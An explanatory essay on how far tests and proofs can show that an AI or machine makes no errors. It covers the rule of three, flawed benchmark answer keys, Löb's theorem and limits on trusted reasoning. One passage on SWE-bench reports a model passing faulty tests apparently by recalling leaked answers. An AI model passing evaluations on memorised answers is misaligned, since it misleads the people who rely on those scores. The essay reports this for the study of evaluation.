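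## Showing that an agent does not err

An inspection machine may work perfectly on the day it arrives at the factory, but the buyer can't yet tell it from a machine that mislabels one part in 5,000. The buyer needs evidence that the machine is free of error, and the most obvious evidence is a test in which it makes no mistakes.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the machine labels n parts correctly in a row. If it errs with probability p on each part, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so we can look for the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

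(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent makes no errors in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would produce an error-free result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without a complication. After 100 such operations, the risk could still be 3%. After a million error-free trials, the error rate could still be three per million, and no number of trials brings the limit down to zero.

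For the million-step puzzle run, the upper limit on errors depends on what counts as a trial. If each step is a trial, the limit is about three errors per million steps, and at that rate another run of the same length would have only a 5% chance of being flawless. If the whole run is one trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of runs that fail, which is equivalent. The estimated 99.9% chance of a flawless run came from the voting margins, not from the absence of errors.

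The limit is also not an estimate of the error rate. Suppose an old machine made 50 errors in 10,000 trials (0.5%) and a new one made none in 300. The new machine's upper limit is 1%, and a manager who treated that limit as its error rate would keep the old machine, even though the new one has made no errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such attempts to be conservative can backfire when people use the limits in further decisions. It recommends using everything known about the machine and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

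*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when people add several limits together. If ten components each pass 1,000 trials, each has a limit of 0.3%, and these add up to 3% for the whole machine. But if the ten error rates added up to 0.3%, all ten components would have only a 5% chance of passing. The proper limit for the whole machine is therefore 0.3%.

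### One failure in a billion hours

For some machines, three errors per million is far too many. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

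By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most once per billion hours on average takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They worked out how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights.

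| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies. Speeding up the tests helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If it gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A flight control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so its tests would take about as long as real use.

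Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten the work enough either, because the most frequent faults are removed first and the rest take longer to find. In data from one military control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that reaching an average of 289 time units between failures required testing for 22 times that long, and reaching an average of 1,054 required testing for 70 times that long. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a trend from six experimental programs to the airliner target and estimated that, even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply add the failure-free hours from before the repair to those after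 it.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how confident an observer should be after a clean test. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, in a sense they define exactly, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours and a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is one in a million. To expect a billion clean hours with even odds, the observer must first have seen a billion.

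Greater confidence has to come from evidence other than the test, such as a company's past success. If its methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and we knew nothing about them beforehand, the formula in Littlewood and Strigini's article gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next program will be sufficiently reliable too. That is far from certainty, and it assumes that the new program resembles the old ones and that somebody established how reliable those were.

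Looking back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good design and proof are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. Suppose engineers have good grounds for a 90% chance that a program is perfect, and consider every error rate between 0 and 100% equally likely if it is not. An imperfect program would then have a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing 1,000 trials without an error, so a clean test would reduce the chance that the program is imperfect from 10% to about 1 in 9,000. The program's chance of ever making an error would be no higher than that, even if it ran for a billion hours.

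The result depends heavily on the engineers' starting assumptions. If an imperfect program would err only once in a million trials, it would almost certainly pass the same test, so the chance that the program is imperfect would stay at almost 10%. If the engineers had weak grounds for the original 90%, passing the test would not correct that.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini object both to engineers who reject probabilities for software altogether and to those who cite the impossibility of testing as a reason to certify systems without using probabilities. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they would rather regulators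 knew this before deciding whether to accept the risk. They also say they have not set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, because a protection system with a few lines of code allows much stronger evidence than an air traffic network.

### Tests that differ from later use

All these calculations assume that later cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a machine labels a million flat parts correctly and the factory then starts making curved ones. The rule of three still gives three errors per million for flat parts, but the machine could be wrong about every curved part.

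If we know how much the mixture of cases can change, we can adjust the limit. Suppose no kind of part is more than five times as common in later use as it was in the test. The error rate can then grow at most fivefold, so the limit becomes 15/n. If later use includes a kind of part that was absent from the test, no such factor exists and the test gives no limit. The test also gives no limit when an opponent chooses the inputs, as with images altered to fool a classifier, because the opponent can pick a rare failing case every time.

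Bridge engineers can avoid testing every load by loading a beam well beyond what it will carry in use, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle the numbers 5,380 and 5,382 correctly and fail on 5,381. They add that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program, so a test in one environment could not be used to predict how the program would perform in another.

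### When the answer key is wrong

Since 1993, computers have become fast enough for engineers to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the doubt then shifts to the testing equipment, including the "oracle" that supplies the correct answers. A test can confirm an error rate of three per million only if the oracle is wrong less often than that.

Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 X-rays and gets 20 of them wrong, and these labels become the answer key for a test. Program A is right about all 1,000 but disagrees with the key on those 20, so it scores 98%. Program B learned from the same radiologist's earlier work. It repeats 15 of the 20 mistakes and makes no others, so it scores 99.5% and ranks above Program A, although it is right only 98.5% of the time. To get a perfect score, a program would have to repeat all 20 mistakes.

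Researchers who study image recognition found long ago that the labels used to test a system can be wrong. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. They used software to flag implausible labels and paid people to check a large share of them. About half of the labels checked were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. On images with corrected labels, larger models often did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labeling mistakes.

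Similar audits of tests for language models followed. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Wrong answers in a key can also hide models' real mistakes, because developers may blame the key for every remaining failure. In early 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up a set of older tests and found that leading models still failed some simple problems, including elementary math word problems.

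FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, its publisher, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch as saying that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

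### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in real software and checks its fix with hidden tests rather than against a written answer. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI selected 500 of them in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

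In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test tried to import a function called "get_annotation". That name was not in the problem description, so any repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, so a model that repaired every bug properly without guessing the hidden requirements might have scored only about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. Models that had seen the answers could also pass faulty tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and the software version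 that introduced it. Such a test also differs from later use, because a new bug has no published solution yet.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these in detail, a researcher reviewed their findings, and 200 tasks (27.4% of all public tasks) were judged broken. Five engineers also judged each flagged task and found 249 (34.1% of all public tasks) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

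In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The score therefore includes some incomplete repairs, as well as leaving out some correct ones.

Audits can introduce their own bias. If auditors re-examine only the questions that models get wrong, as OpenAI did with the 138 problems, they will find cases where the answer key is wrong and the model is right, but miss cases where both are wrong in the same way. AI systems can make thorough audits practical by looking for faulty questions, but they may share mistakes with the systems that will later take the test. A proof checker can settle some of these cases in mathematics, and a factory can cut the part open to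 check it.

### What a system cannot prove about its own proofs

If outside tests have such limits, one might hope that an agent could show from the inside that its reasoning is sound. Mathematical logic limits this too. Imagine a system that proves statements from fixed axioms, like a proof assistant, and can also reason about what it is able to prove. It would be useful if the system could establish, for every statement P, that

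if the system proves P, then P is true.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system with enough arithmetic can prove this sentence for a given P only if it can already prove P itself. The proof uses a statement S constructed to mean "if the system proves S, then P is true". Assume that the system can prove "if the system proves P, then P is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves S. It then also proves that it proves S. Since S means "if the system proves S, then P is true", it can combine the two and prove P.
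2. By the assumption, if the system proves P, then P is true. So if the system proves S, then P is true.
3. That is exactly what S means, so the system has now proved S.
4. The system can verify that it has proved S, and by step 2 it follows that P is true. The system has therefore proved P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system could prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, it could prove every statement, including "0 = 1". Taking P to be "0 = 1" gives Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

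Despite the theorem, a system with stronger axioms can often prove that a weaker one is sound. In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own logical core, but he had to add a further axiom to cover the full logic. Anyone who doubts the original axioms has even more reason to doubt the enlarged set, so this kind of proof is most useful for finding programming mistakes in the core.

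In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how Löb's theorem limits agents that redesign themselves. Suppose an agent replaces its program only if it can prove that the new program's conclusions will be true. If the new program uses the same axioms, the theorem implies that the agent cannot prove this. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. An agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof avoids this obstacle but loses the guarantee that its successor's conclusions will be true.

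### The preface paradox and self-doubt

People face a related difficulty without any formal axioms. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every claim in a book. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and writes in the preface that this one surely does. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. If all the other claims are correct, the sentence in the preface is false, so a book with such a preface always contains at least one error.

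If a book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. Its author can therefore be confident of each claim and also confident that at least one is false, and these probabilities are consistent. A conflict appears only when we turn high probabilities into plain beliefs and require those beliefs to be consistent.

In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), the philosopher David Christensen concluded that rational people need not have consistent beliefs, as long as their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Others still require consistency and say that a person should believe only that each claim is very probable. An inspection machine would follow this second view by attaching a probability to each label, as a forecaster does.

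Christensen argued in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007) that even a thinker who never makes a mistake in logic can have reason to doubt her own reasoning. He imagined such a thinker who has just proved a theorem and then gets strong evidence that somebody has given her a drug that makes people reason badly without noticing. The drug has not affected her, and her proof is correct. Christensen held that she should still become less confident in the theorem, because she can't rule out that the drug is working, and checking the proof again would rely on the same reasoning. But an ideal thinker is supposed to be certain of every logical truth. He concluded that two ideals conflict, since respecting the evidence about her own reasoning prevents her from respecting logic fully.

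Michael Titelbaum replied in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that nobody can rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the proof supports the theorem, misleading evidence about a drug cannot make it rational to give the theorem up. Declan Smithies similarly argued that an ideal thinker's grounds for believing logical truths do not depend on experience, so evidence about drugs cannot weaken them. On this view, self-doubt is appropriate for thinkers who may fall short of the ideal. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio took a position in between, arguing that someone who ignores the warning may still know the theorem but is following a bad policy, because the same habit would lead her to keep believing false conclusions in other cases.

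Her distinction is useful for machines because engineers choose policies rather than single beliefs. Suppose 100 machines receive a reliable warning that 90 of them have a faulty processor, and none can tell from the inside whether it is affected. A rule to ignore the warning would give the right result for ten machines and leave 90 making mistakes. A rule to stop and wait for a technician would make the ten good machines decline questions they would have answered correctly. Engineers would normally choose the second rule, even though it sometimes prevents a machine that never errs from acting on its correct conclusions.

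### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn the difference between being free of error and being known to be so into a theorem. They use three definitions for a system that either answers a question or abstains:

- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
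- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs or tests, and it may be mistaken.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version concerns the question of whether a program always stops. Let A be a system that answers "well-behaved" if it concludes that a program always stops, and assume for now that A itself always stops and involves no chance. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which resembles the one in the halting argument:

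1. G runs A on G's own text.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", G enters an endless loop.
3. If A outputs anything else, G stops.

If A output "well-behaved", G would never stop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore does not output it, so G stops. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G is well-behaved, but A has to abstain because outputting that conclusion would make it false.

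This version requires hardly any trust, since anyone could run G and watch it stop. Trust matters more in the general version, which also covers systems that act at random or sometimes run for ever. There, G takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that P is well-behaved, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a result different from P's. Otherwise, G returns 0. If A is accurate, P stops whenever G runs it, so G always stops.

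Suppose there were a genuine record of A concluding that G is well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, G would have to return a result different from its own. No program can do that, so G would never stop and A's conclusion would be false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of reaching this conclusion, even at random. Nobody can confirm that G stops on every input by running it, because there are infinitely many inputs. People know that it does only because they assume that A is accurate.

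The engineers could give A the same assumption about itself. A could then derive that G always stops, but as soon as it output this, the assumption would be false. Training a new system to recognise G would not help either. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new system would have its own version of G, much as in the halting argument.

The theorem also has a version for finite problems. In this version, a program asks A whether the program will stop within a trillion steps. The program stops at once if A outputs "no", and otherwise runs for ever. If A output "no" early on, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore abstain unless it takes nearly a trillion steps, when its answer would come too late for the program to stop within the limit. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time.

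Allowing some error in stated probabilities doesn't remove the obstacle. In another version, A may answer "halts" at random, as long as the probability that it does so is within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting. The program runs A many times to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, then loops forever if so and stops if not. If A always finishes, it can meet the standard only by abstaining every time, and the program then stops with a probability of at least 99%. The standard must hold for every program, not only on average, so it is much stricter than ordinary calibration.

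### Lucas, Penrose and the standard of human level

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). For any consistent machine that proves statements of arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a true sentence that the machine cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something the machine cannot.

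The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent. The machine can often prove this conditional too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician must also know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to match all of the mathematician's reasoning, this means knowing that his own reasoning is consistent, and people have no proof of that. Mathematicians do make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves.

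C. H. Whitely answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence seems to be true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. This does not show that other people are cleverer than Lucas.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the main objection by stating the missing premise. They prove what follows if people assume that A is accurate, without claiming that people can see that it is. They also say that they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible machine. If the assumption is wrong, people's argument about G also fails, and people may declare that a program always stops when it doesn't.

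The definition of human-level reasoning remains open to dispute because it requires success on every problem that any human can provably solve, so a system can fail it on one specially constructed problem. We can construct such problems for people too. Suppose a program asks Jones whether it will stop, loops forever if she types "yes", and stops otherwise. If Jones is accurate, she can't type "yes", although Smith, who trusts her, can correctly say that the program stops. By the same definition, Jones does not reason at human level either.

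The theorem would not apply if the definition required a system to solve only 99% of the problems that people actually meet. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could fail on their examples and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Imamura's result on abstention similarly shows that a system must decline some questions, but not how many of them people will ask. The theorem allows a system to be both accurate and trusted, but such a system must sometimes abstain where people who trust it can answer.

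Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such questions could occasionally come up in practice. For example, a factory might ask a model to verify control software that calls the same model while running. The model may have to answer "don't know", but a second system that the software never calls could still answer correctly.
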